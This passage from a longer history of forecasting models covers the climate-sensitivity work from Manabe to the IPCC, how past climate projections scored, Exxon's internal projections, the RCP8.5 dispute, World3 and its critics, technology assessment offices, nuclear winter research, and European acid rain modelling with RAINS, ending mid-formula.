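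They then ran the model with 300 ppm and 600 ppm of carbon dioxide. With average cloud, the doubling warmed the surface by 2.36 °C. When they held the absolute amount of water vapour constant instead, the surface warmed by only 1.33 °C. The difference comes from a feedback, a response to warming that causes more warming. Each degree of warming added enough water vapour to the air to warm the surface by about another 0.44 °C. That extra warming added more vapour in turn, so the total was 1.33 × (1 + 0.44 + 0.44² + …), or about 2.4 °C.

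Most of the infrared radiation that escapes to space leaves from air several kilometres up. Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which this radiation escapes, and the higher air is colder and radiates less. The Earth then absorbs more energy than it emits and warms until the two balance. Since temperature falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre of altitude, raising the average height of escape by about 150 metres eventually warms the ground by about 1 °C.

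In the model, the stratosphere (the layer above the weather) cooled while the surface warmed. A brighter sun would have warmed both. Balloons and satellites later measured a cooling stratosphere. This is good evidence that the model had the right cause of the warming as well as roughly the right amount.

The column had no seasons, continents or ocean currents, and its clouds could not change. Manabe and Wetherald also assumed that relative humidity stayed fixed, rather than deriving it. That assumption has held up fairly well against later observations of the global average, but clouds have been far harder to model.

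### The Charney report

In 1979 the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences whether such results were credible. A small group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for a week that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. By then, Manabe's group and another led by the NASA scientist James Hansen had simulated the climate of the whole globe in three dimensions. Charney's group checked those simulations for anything the modellers had missed, without running new ones.

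The models that Charney's group examined gave a warming of about 2 to 3.5 °C for doubled carbon dioxide. The group judged that errors in how the models treated clouds could put the true figure half a degree below that range or a degree above it, and so estimated 3 °C, give or take 1.5. The eventual warming from a doubling is called the climate sensitivity. The group reported that it had tried and failed to find any overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same central value with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Four decades of work had raised the low end of the range by 1 °C and lowered the high end by 0.5 °C.

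Charney's group also saw that the oceans would delay the warming, because they take decades or longer to heat up. This delay makes it risky to wait for visible warming before acting. The risk was stated in the report's foreword: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

Anyone can combine Charney's figure with Keeling's record. The effect of carbon dioxide on the Earth's energy balance, its forcing, is approximately

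5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre

where C is the present concentration, C₀ the baseline and ln the natural logarithm. The logarithm appears because carbon dioxide already blocks the wavelengths it absorbs best, and each further addition works mainly at the edges. Every doubling therefore has the same effect, 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre.

A rise from 280 to 431 ppm produces a forcing of 5.35 × ln(431/280) = 5.35 × 0.431, or about 2.3 watts per square metre. That is 62% of the forcing from a doubling. At 3 °C per doubling, the eventual warming is 0.62 × 3, or about 1.9 °C. Charney's full range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C gives 0.9 to 2.8 °C.

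The world has warmed by about 1.4 °C so far, compared with the 1.9 °C that carbon dioxide alone would cause if it stayed at 431 ppm long enough for the oceans to finish warming. The 1.4 °C also includes the effects of methane and other greenhouse gases, which add to the warming, and of sulphate particles from burning coal and oil, which reflect sunlight and offset part of it.

### How the old projections turned out

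*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. The main count covers 17 projections and excludes the one from 2007, which had too few years of later measurements for a useful test. For ten of the 17, the difference between the projected and measured temperature trends was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four others predicted too much warming and three too little.

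A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to carbon dioxide or because the modeller fed it the wrong amount. Hausfather and colleagues wanted to test the physics, because future emissions depend on economies and policies, which a physicist has no special ability to foresee. They therefore divided the warming by the increase in forcing, both in the model and in the real world, and multiplied the result by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

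For example, a model might have projected warming of 0.3 °C a decade while assuming that forcing would grow by 0.6 watts per square metre a decade. If the real figures were 0.2 °C and 0.4 watts, the projection was 50% too warm. But in both cases the surface warmed by 0.5 °C for each watt per square metre, so the error came entirely from the assumed forcing, not from the model's response to it. After correction for differences in forcing, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

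Hansen's projections of 1988, which he presented to the US Senate that summer, are the most famous case. He ran three scenarios, which are assumed future paths, not forecasts. Emissions grew rapidly in Scenario A and more slowly in Scenario B, which he called perhaps the most plausible. In Scenario C, drastic cuts held forcing roughly constant after 2000. Warming under Scenario B was about 54% too high. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because methane and gases such as CFCs increased less than Hansen assumed. Adjusting for this leaves an excess of about 21%. Part of that excess arises because the model's air temperatures are compared with measurements that use water temperatures at sea, which makes models look about 7% too warm. Hausfather and colleagues considered the remaining difference small enough to count the scenario as consistent with the observations, though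 Hansen's model had a sensitivity of 4.2 °C, near the top of Charney's range.

In a comment under Gavin Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Roger Pielke Jr, a political scientist and persistent critic of how climate scientists check their forecasts, welcomed what he saw as confirmation that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He agreed that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but objected that temperatures had come in below the forecast. This is true for Scenarios A and B, though not for C, and it matters to a planner who relied on the most plausible scenario in 1988. It matters much less to somebody deciding whether to cut emissions, because that decision depends on how much warming each extra tonne causes.

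There are better reasons for caution about the figure of 14 out of 17. Schmidt, a co-author of the study, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model. He also acknowledges that the correction fails where forcing does not rise steadily, as in Scenario C. The correction relies on estimates of the real forcing, which are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much sunlight pollution particles reflect, and the wider that uncertainty, the easier it is for a model to pass the test. Several models from the 1970s also got the temperature right partly by luck, because ignoring the way oceans delay warming made them too warm, while ignoring every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide made them too cool.

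Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average score was 0.69, with or without the correction. This is a strong result, particularly for the forecasts from the 1970s, because the world then seemed to have been cooling for some decades.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

The oil company Exxon had its own climate researchers from the late 1970s, and for a few years it used a tanker to measure carbon dioxide over the sea. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) collected every projection in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003 and tested them by the same method as Hausfather and colleagues. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the test. The average projected warming was 0.20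 °C a decade, about the same as in government and university models. The company's scientists had also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around the year 2000, which was close to when it was detected.

In 1999, however, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, publicly dismissed climate projections as the product of unproven models or speculation. ExxonMobil rejects the charge that it hid what it knew. Its scientists did publish much of their work, and some of the projections in its files came from outside models. The projections' good scores are therefore only partly independent evidence that the physics was sound. They are stronger evidence that the company's managers had access to a sound forecast while telling the public that no such forecast was possible.

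Exxon never dominated climate research the way Kehoe's laboratory had dominated research on lead. Keeling's readings and Manabe's models were public, so the company could cast doubt on them but could not prevent anyone from checking them. Governments could still delay, because no rule required them to act once the evidence reached a certain strength.

### Where the models are weak

The successes above concern the planet's average temperature. The models are much less reliable for rain and heat in a particular place, which farmers and city engineers need to know about. A typical global model divides the world into boxes about 100 kilometres wide. Clouds and thunderstorms are smaller than that, so modellers represent them with approximate rules. Many models still produce a nonexistent second band of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific. Local weather also varies more from year to year than the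 global average does, so a regional projection can take decades longer to confirm or refute.

Some newer models also overestimate warming. Among those that research centres completed around 2020, sensitivity ranged from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C, and a sizeable minority exceeded Charney's upper limit of 4.5 °C, mainly because of changes in how they treat low clouds, especially over the Southern Ocean. Several of the most sensitive models fail to reproduce the warming of recent decades or the temperatures of the last ice age, even though they are more detailed than earlier models. In 2021 the IPCC stopped giving every model equal weight and used other evidence to weight its temperature projections. Researchers who take a plain average of all the models, as was once normal, will now overstate the likely warming.

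The year 2023, by contrast, was warmer than expected and broke the previous temperature record by an unusually wide margin. 2024 was warmer still, at about 1.55 °C above the late nineteenth century. In March 2024 Schmidt wrote that 2023 had been up to 0.2 °C warmer than climate scientists could account for. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, explains part of the jump. Cleaner ship fuel probably contributed, because sulphur from ships had been making clouds brighter. Satellites also recorded a loss of low cloud. If that loss was a response to warming, climate sensitivity may lie in the upper part of the range, but if it was a passing fluctuation, it has little bearing on the estimate. The year 2025 was slightly cooler, but two or three years are too few to settle a question about trends that last decades.

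### The dispute over RCP8.5

The longest-running argument about climate projections is over the models' inputs. In 2011 researchers published four standard scenarios so that modelling groups could use the same inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. In this scenario, carbon dioxide reaches about 935 ppm, which accounts for 6.5 of those watts by the formula above. Other gases account for most of the rest.

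RCP8.5's designers meant it as the upper end of what might happen without climate policy. Thousands of later studies used it, and many called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected future. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that this was misleading, because the scenario required an enormous expansion in coal use when cheaper energy was already displacing coal. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that total emissions up to 2020 had followed RCP8.5 more closely than any of the other three scenarios, and that it remained useful for projections to the middle of the century. Both claims can be true, since the four scenarios hardly differ in their early decades. The defence is weakest for 2100, the year for which studies reported the most alarming results.

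Scientists still have reasons to run an extreme scenario, though these don't justify presenting the results as the likely future. A strong signal stands out from the noise, so it can help them learn how ice sheets or forests respond. Warming soils might also release more carbon than expected, and concentrations could then end up high even if emissions don't.

Detlef van Vuuren, who had also led the overview of the 2011 scenarios, and his colleagues largely conceded the point in the scenario set for the next round of models. They judged that emissions as high as those of RCP8.5's successor had become implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, existing climate policies and recent trends, so the new "high" scenario has lower emissions. Critics can fairly say that the correction took too long, and that the delay left many impact studies describing, for years, a world that was becoming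 less and less likely. The correction did not undermine the models' physics, which Hausfather and colleagues had tested separately from the assumed emissions.

### Models that learn from data

Since about 2022, researchers have trained neural networks on decades of past weather, and the networks now forecast the coming days about as well as conventional models while using a fraction of the computing power. Climate is harder to simulate because small errors accumulate over long simulations. NeuralGCM, presented by Google researchers and colleagues in 2024, still uses physical equations for the large-scale movement of air, but uses a neural network for clouds and other small processes. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, simulates the whole atmosphere with a neural network trained on data, and can cover about 1,500 years in a day.

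This speed is most useful for studying rare events. To estimate the chance of a once-in-a-thousand-years heatwave, scientists need many thousands of simulated years, which conventional models can seldom produce. Learned models may also lead to better rules for clouds, the main source of disagreement since Charney's time.

Their weakness is that training data from the past don't include the climate they are supposed to predict. NeuralGCM gave unrealistic results when its developers imposed sea temperatures far above the modern range. A version of ACE2 trained on simulations with normal, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide performed well when the gas was tripled, which lies between its training cases, but gave unphysical results when the gas quadrupled abruptly. Manabe and Wetherald could calculate the effect of 600 ppm without observations of such a climate because the same laws of radiation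 apply. For conditions outside the record, a learned model still needs training data from a physical model.

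## World models and technology assessment offices, from 1970

In 1970 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to simulate population, industry, farming and pollution for the whole planet. They had no laws as well established as those of radiation to build on. The Club of Rome, an association of industrialists, officials and scientists concerned about global problems, had asked for the study. Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had already modelled factories and cities, published a first attempt in *World Dynamics* (1971). A younger team under Dennis Meadows then built a larger model called World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented its results to the public and sold millions of copies.

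### How World3 works

World3 consists of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as people, machinery, farmland, unmined minerals or long-lived pollution. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock, such as births or deaths per year. A feedback loop exists where a stock affects its own flows. A larger population has more births, but it also has less food per person, which raises the death rate. The program starts in 1900, calculates every flow from the current stocks, updates the stocks, and repeats this in short steps until 2100.

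The loop between industry and minerals shows how overshoot arises. In round numbers close to the model's own, industry turns out goods each year worth a third of the capital that makes them. Firms put 35% of this output into new capital, while a fourteenth of the old capital wears out. About 5% of the capital is busy extracting minerals and adds nothing to output. Capital therefore grows each year by

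0.35 × 0.95/3 − 1/14 = 0.04, or 4%.

If use grows at a rate g, a supply that would last S years at constant use lasts only ln(1 + gS)/g years. Minerals that would last 250 years at the initial rate of use therefore last 60 years if use grows along with capital at a rate of 0.04 a year. Doubling the supply adds 16 years.

Industry starts to shrink well before year 60, because mining companies dig the richest ores first and extraction takes more capital as deposits run down. In World3, extraction ties up 5% of capital until 60% of the minerals are left, then 10% when half are left, 20% when 40% are left, and 50% when 30% are left. In the example, extraction costs stay flat for the first forty years, while use grows fivefold. About eleven years later, with a third of the minerals left, extraction takes so much capital that investment no longer replaces what wears out. Industry is by then too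 large for the remaining deposits to support, and it shrinks. Anyone who had waited for costs to rise would have had about a decade to change course.

In the full model, farms depend on industry for fertiliser and machines, so food production falls soon after industrial output does. Population keeps growing for a while because many people are young and families take years to adjust. Then hunger and poorer health care raise the death rate.

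In the standard run by Meadows and colleagues, which assumes no change in policy, population reaches six billion in 2000 and peaks at seven billion in 2030. Industrial output and food per person both peak in 2015, and pollution peaks in 2035 at eleven times its 1970 level. When the mineral supply is doubled, industry grows for longer and pollution causes the collapse instead. Halting population growth in 1975 and capital growth in 1985 prevents the collapse, but mineral shortages eventually reduce output. Only runs that combine these limits with recycling, pollution control and longer-lasting goods stay stable to 2100.

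The team said it was exploring how the system tends to behave and not predicting dates, but it did not always keep to this. A sequel, *Beyond the Limits* (Meadows, Meadows and Randers, 1992), called collapse within a few decades the most likely result if nothing significant changed.

### The critics

In 1973 the Yale economist William Nordhaus published the best-known attack on Forrester's model, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships in the model and found that Forrester had taken none of them from data or empirical studies. Some conflicted with the data. For example, a higher standard of living by itself made population grow faster in the model, although richer countries had lower birth rates. The model also left out technical progress and the replacement of scarce materials with plentiful ones. Nordhaus showed that plausible changes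 to these assumptions removed the collapse that the model predicted.

Nordhaus was criticizing Forrester's model, not World3, although Ugo Bardi, a chemist who has defended *The Limits to Growth*, thinks he clearly meant to discredit both. Forrester's group replied that Nordhaus had compared countries by income alone, although births in the model also depended on food, crowding and pollution. The Meadows team did use data, and in World3 birth rates fall as incomes rise, but for many relationships there were no data. Donella Meadows, the lead author, later admitted that some of World3's parameters were pure guesses, perhaps right only to within a factor of ten. The thirty-year update, *Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004), still described the relevant data as often poor and incomplete.

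A group at the University of Sussex obtained the models and ran them with other assumptions. Its 1973 book, published in America as *Models of Doom*, reported that the collapse was postponed indefinitely if technology kept improving by one or two per cent a year in several areas at once, such as finding resources, recycling and controlling pollution. The mineral example shows how a difference of a few percentage points, which nobody could measure in advance, can separate collapse from permanent plenty. If the minerals needed for each unit of output fall by 2% a year while output grows by 4%, the supply lasts 90 years instead of 60. If they fall by 5% a year, all future use adds up to only 100 years' worth at the initial rate, and the supply never runs out.

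The Meadows team replied that the Sussex group had avoided the problem by assuming steady improvement, when improvements cost money, take decades to spread and can't continue at the same rate for ever. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that growth is safe, but it doesn't justify the standard run, which left out most further improvement. When Nordhaus returned to the subject twenty years later, he estimated the effect of scarcity directly and found that limited resources and environmental damage slow economic growth by between a quarter and a third of a percentage point a year (Nordhaus 1992), which is a real loss but far from a collapse.

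Julian Simon, an American economist, explained why improvement might continue. A shortage raises prices, and high prices give people a reason to explore, recycle, economise and invent substitutes. World3 contains no prices. In 1980 Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals of Ehrlich's choice would be cheaper in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. All five were, and Ehrlich paid him $576. Simon was partly lucky with the dates, since Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets of this kind during the twentieth century. Simon's argument is strong for metals, which somebody owns and sells, but much weaker for pollution. Drivers paid nothing for the lead they put into the air, so its accumulation never raised a price that would have given them a reason to stop.

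### Fifty years of data

Graham Turner, of Australia's national research agency, compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and reported in 2008 that the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used newer data and four scenarios from a later version of the model. The two that fitted best, both ahead of the standard run, were a run with twice the resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and a run with rapid technical progress, in which output declines moderately. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, searched by computer for the parameters that best reproduced the data. The resulting run still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, with peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than before.

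These results show that World3 can reproduce half a century of growth. They can't yet test the downturn because, as Herrington acknowledges, the scenarios with and without a collapse look much alike until about 2020. A match favours one model over another only if that model made the observed data more probable, and here both predicted growth. World population reached about six billion in 2000, as in the standard run, but United Nations demographers had been projecting roughly that since the 1950s without modelling any limits. In 2011 population passed the standard run's peak of seven billion, and it is now above eight billion.

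Recalibrating a model makes a good fit easier. According to a commentary, *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, Nebel and colleagues varied 35 parameters to match eight series of data. With so many adjustable parameters, a model can closely follow a rising curve for the wrong reasons. Nebel and colleagues warn that their calibration holds only for the rising part of the curves, because a collapse would change the social relationships that the model keeps fixed.

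The main test of the forecast is now beginning. The website Resilience says industrial output will start to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. On the blog senecaeffect, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* compares the recalibrated curve with world production of motor vehicles, which has not slumped as predicted. One industry over two or three years is weak evidence either way. But if total industrial output is still rising in the mid-2030s, the recalibrated model's timing will be hard to defend.

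### Why society is harder to simulate than the air

Climate modellers can use the conservation of energy to check their models. If the energy entering and leaving Manabe and Wetherald's column of air had not balanced, they would have known that something was wrong, whatever they assumed about clouds. World3's accounts of people and machines are correct, but no law of nature fixes how many children a family wants or how much of its income a country invests, so a modeller can get these wrong without causing any error in the arithmetic.

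The parameters of world models also change over time. Carbon dioxide absorbs the same wavelengths today as in 1967, but the average number of children per woman has fallen from nearly five around 1970 to about 2.3. The lifetime of industrial capital was among the parameters that Nebel and colleagues had to change most. In the mineral example, lengthening it from 14 to 20 years raises the growth of capital from 4% a year to 6%. Weather forecasters can also check their models against new observations every day, whereas a theory about the world economy's behaviour over a century can be tested only once, because there is only one world economy.

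Finally, people react to forecasts. If savers hear that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. If governments hear that a pollutant will ruin the forests, they may cut it, and critics can then call the warning a false alarm. Meadows and colleagues hoped their standard run would be proved wrong by this kind of response. Economists and sociologists can try to include such reactions in a model, but they then have to predict how people will respond to the model's results.

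Climate projections also depend on human choices that are hard to predict, but only through their inputs, so Hausfather and colleagues could test the physics separately. In World3, human choices enter almost every loop, so the model has no part that anyone could test separately and trust for the whole century. World3 is more useful for showing how delays can turn growth into overshoot than for predicting whether or when overshoot will happen.

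### Two institutions of 1972

In 1972, the year *The Limits to Growth* appeared, the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to judge claims like the book's without a world model. The law required it to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Congressional committees asked for studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided which to approve. For each study, staff recruited a panel of outside experts and members of interested groups, who criticised the drafts but had no veto. The report set out policy options and what each would probably cost or achieve, without recommending one.

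The OTA produced about 750 reports. Its 1983 study of lie detectors found little scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. In 1991 the OTA told Congress how the United States could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 to 35% from their 1987 level within about 25 years, but Congress did not adopt the programme. Most of the OTA's work answered questions that committees were already asking, so it provided less early warning than the law had promised.

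In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised smaller government looked for cuts in Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of that budget. Critics said its reports took too long, often well over a year, and that other congressional agencies could do the work. Some conservatives also thought it was biased towards the Democrats, partly because its studies in the 1980s had cast doubt on President Reagan's plans for missile defence. It had few defenders, since many members of Congress had never used it. The complaint about speed had some merit, but Congress could have asked for shorter reports instead of abolishing the office.

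Congress defunded the OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so it could reopen the office with a single appropriation. Supporters have repeatedly tried to secure one. In 2019 the House included $6 million for the OTA in a spending bill, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. That year, a review commissioned by Congress recommended strengthening existing congressional agencies instead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had done a few technology assessments since 2002 and formed a larger team for them in 2019. Britain and Germany set up parliamentary technology assessment offices around 1990, partly modeled on the OTA, and still have them.

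The other institution of 1972 was the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), based in a palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Scientific organisations from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it that October after six years of talks that President Johnson had started. Its members were academies and similar bodies, not governments, so scientists from both blocs could work on common problems such as energy, water and food without negotiating for their states. This only partly protected the institute from politics. The Reagan administration ended American government support in the early 1980s, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had to take over the American membership.

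IIASA avoided building a world model in its early years, but held a series of conferences at which rival modellers had to explain their assumptions to one another. Nordhaus worked there in 1975 and wrote one of the first papers on what it would cost to limit carbon dioxide. Bill Keepin, a visiting scientist, showed that the projections in IIASA's large 1981 energy study largely repeated the assumptions fed into them, and that modest changes in assumed costs altered the results sharply. The Sussex group had found the same trouble in World3. IIASA had more success with acid rain, a narrower problem, where it could model the movement of a few pollutants and leave the political choices to negotiators.

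### Nuclear winter

A nuclear war would begin suddenly, but some of its worst effects might unfold over years, and nobody can measure them in advance, so foreseeing them depends on simulation. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that such a war could burn a million square kilometres of forest and produce 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke. This smoke would block between half and nearly all of the noon sunlight over much of the northern hemisphere, as Superinteressante's *O que é inverno nuclear?* recounts.

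In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated how a nuclear war would affect temperature. They modeled the atmosphere as a single column of air, as Manabe and Wetherald had done, but added smoke from burning cities. Dark smoke high in the air absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground, so the upper air warms and the surface cools. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C within weeks, a result they called nuclear winter.

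The one-column model of nuclear winter left out the oceans, whose heat would keep nearby land warmer. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model in 1986, the summer cooling over land was only about a third as large, and some people began to speak of a nuclear autumn. The idea of nuclear winter lost more credibility in 1991, when Sagan and others warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disturb the climate over much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low and washed out within days or weeks. However, a burning city might send its smoke much higher than the separate well fires did.

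Newer climate models revived the idea of nuclear winter because they represent the upper atmosphere better. Sunlight heats the smoke, which then rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. Satellites recorded this on a small scale in 2017, when smoke from Canadian forest fires rose above 20 kilometres. In simulations published in 2007, five million tonnes of soot from a war between India and Pakistan cooled the world by more than 1 °C for several years. A 2022 study estimated that crop failures after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

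All these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves for an Indian–Pakistani war and found that too little soot rose high enough to change the climate much. Critics replied that the team had based its fires on a suburb of Atlanta, which contains much less fuel than a dense Asian city. Two years later scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that either result was possible, depending on how much fuel a city contains per square metre.

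Congress asked for an independent review in 2021. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds the most uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would respond to the damage. Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture Toon gave in October, lists steps including the choice of targets, the fuel, the ignition of fires, the production of smoke, its rise and its removal by rain. If an analyst multiplies five such factors, each of which might be twice or half the best estimate, and the errors are independent, the amount of soot is typically uncertain by a factor of about five either way. If the errors all lean in the same direction, the factor is 32.

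Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. They agree fairly well on what a given amount of soot in the stratosphere would do, but much less on how much would get there. The National Academies recommended that several groups run their models on the same cases, as climate modellers have long done. Members of the committee also wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the whole range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That would help planners, provided the range still includes the extreme cases, because even a one-in-ten chance of losing most of the world's harvest would be the most important fact about a nuclear war.

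### The United Nations panel

The United Nations (UN) had last assessed the effects of nuclear war in 1988. On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly's resolution *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) created an independent panel of 21 scientists to conduct a new assessment. The panel is to cover effects from the local to the planetary scale, over periods from days to decades, and to identify where scientists agree. It can review existing studies and commission new ones, including simulations. Its members are unpaid and serve in a personal capacity, and the General Assembly has asked states for voluntary contributions to support the work.

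OHS Career's *UN seeks nuclear update* reports that 144 states voted for the panel at the committee stage and three voted against. Those three were France, Russia and the United Kingdom, all nuclear-armed. China voted in favour, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The panel can work without these states' consent, but it will have to use assumed scenarios because some of the most important inputs, such as likely targets and the size of an attack, are military secrets.

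The panel first met in September 2025 and elected the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto as its chair. Cetto (2025), in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, described three working groups. They cover physical effects, including fires and climate; direct harm to people, farming and ecosystems; and knock-on effects on economies and governments. By April 2026 the panel had twenty members, according to Nakamitsu (2026), in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*. The UN's calendar listed a meeting in Geneva for 14 to 18 September, and in November Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) still described the work as under way. The General Assembly expects to consider the final report in 2027.

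## Acid rain in Europe, from 1972: shared measurements and a model for negotiators

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide when they burn. In the air the gas forms sulphuric acid, and rain carries the acid to the ground, where it can kill fish and wash nutrients out of the soil. The English chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852, but hardly anyone followed up his work. A century later Eville Gorham studied the problem in England and Canada. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) recounts that his research met with what he called a "thundering silence". The paper is partly a first-hand account, because several of the researchers who wrote it had worked on acid rain for decades.

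In October 1967, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article accusing the nations of Europe of waging chemical warfare on one another. He argued that sulphur from other countries was making Sweden's rain and lakes more acid. Unlike the doctors who warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, he had years of measurements to support his warning. They came from a network that the soil scientist Hans Egnér had set up in 1947 to measure how much fertiliser crops received from the air. Since 1954, it had covered much of Europe.

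Sweden raised acid rain at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly Western industrial countries. Taller chimneys cleaned the air nearby by sending the sulphur further away, but most delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that such chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, won them over only when he reminded them that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

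For the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm, Swedish scientists estimated that half the country's lakes and rivers would become critically acid within fifty years if emissions kept rising as before. The OECD then ran a joint study with eleven countries. Researchers listed each country's emissions, measured sulphur in air and rain, and used a model of the winds to work out where the sulphur went. They set out the results in tables called blame matrices. In 1977 the OECD concluded that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country.

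### Figures that rivals could accept

Governments had good reason to doubt one another's figures. A country that exports sulphur gains by understating its emissions, and one that receives it gains by exaggerating the damage. Shared measurements make both harder. Suppose the model predicts 4 units of sulphur at stations downwind of a country, based on the emissions it reports, and the stations keep measuring 7. If the model does well everywhere else, the report is probably wrong. This check works only if the stations use the same methods. If a laboratory's readings are 20% too high, its country will seem to import more sulphur than it does, so laboratories have to analyse identical samples and compare results.

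The European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP) took over this work in 1977. It had one modelling centre in Oslo and another in Moscow, so neither side in the Cold War had to rely entirely on the other's calculations. In November 1979 governments from both blocs signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. The treaty incorporated EMEP but set no limits on emissions.

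In 1984 a separate agreement, or protocol, gave EMEP long-term funding from the member states. Charles David Keeling never had such funding for his carbon dioxide record, and neither did the convention's programmes for monitoring pollution's effects on forests, lakes and elsewhere. Grennfelt and colleagues say these programmes therefore lack a common, easily accessible source of data and enough money to standardise their methods.

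### A forest alarm and a flat cut

In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was releasing toxic aluminium in soils and seriously threatened Europe's forests. Newspapers printed many photographs of dying trees. The damage was severe where Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia met, an area that burned a lot of high-sulphur brown coal, but elsewhere scientists found it hard to show that acid rain was the main cause. A large Norwegian programme between 1972 and 1980 had firmly linked acid rain to the loss of salmon and trout, but found no significant evidence of harm to Norwegian forests. West Germany nevertheless ordered its power stations to clean their exhaust in 1983. This was the fastest action on acid rain, and it owed much to Ulrich's warning, even though that warning was partly a false alarm.

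In the Helsinki protocol of 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the sulphur crossing their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that governments reached this agreement without an integrated model. The 30% target was a simple figure that looked fair and that enough governments would accept, but nobody had calculated that it would save a particular lake or forest. By 1993 the members had together cut their emissions by more than half, which suggests that the target required little effort from many of them.

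### How much acid a lake can take

Industry and negotiators wanted a sounder basis for the next round of talks, and Nordic experts proposed using the critical load, the amount of a pollutant an ecosystem can receive without significant long-term harm. The *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* that governments signed in 1994 includes "according to present knowledge" in the definition of a critical load, so scientists can revise the figures without governments having to renegotiate the principle.

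To calculate a critical load, scientists choose something to protect, such as trout, find the water chemistry at which it begins to suffer, and then work out how much acid would produce that chemistry. Suppose the rocks around a lake release enough minerals each year to neutralise the acid from 0.5 grams of sulphur per square metre. If the fish need a fifth of those minerals to stay in the water, the critical load is 0.4 grams. Limestone neutralises far more acid than granite, which is why Scandinavia is so sensitive. An expert group recommended limits between 0.2 and 2 grams a year for different ecosystems, whereas the worst-hit parts of Central Europe received more than 10 grams in 1980.

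### RAINS

In 1983 IIASA, the East–West institute near Vienna, began to build a model called RAINS, short for Regional Acidification Information and Simulation. *Science and Strategies in Europe* (Alcamo, Shaw and Hordijk, 1991) describes an early version, which covered 27 countries. The model first calculates emissions from the fuel each country burns. For example, burning a million tonnes of coal with 2% sulphur emits 19,000 tonnes of sulphur if 5% of the sulphur stays in the ash. The model then uses a table derived from EMEP's model to find the share of each country's sulphur that falls on each 150-by-150-kilometre square of a map. Other parts estimate the effects on soils and lakes and the cost of cleaning up.

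Users can also run the model backwards, from a target to the cheapest way of meeting it. In simplified form, it has to

minimise Σᵢ cᵢ(rᵢ)

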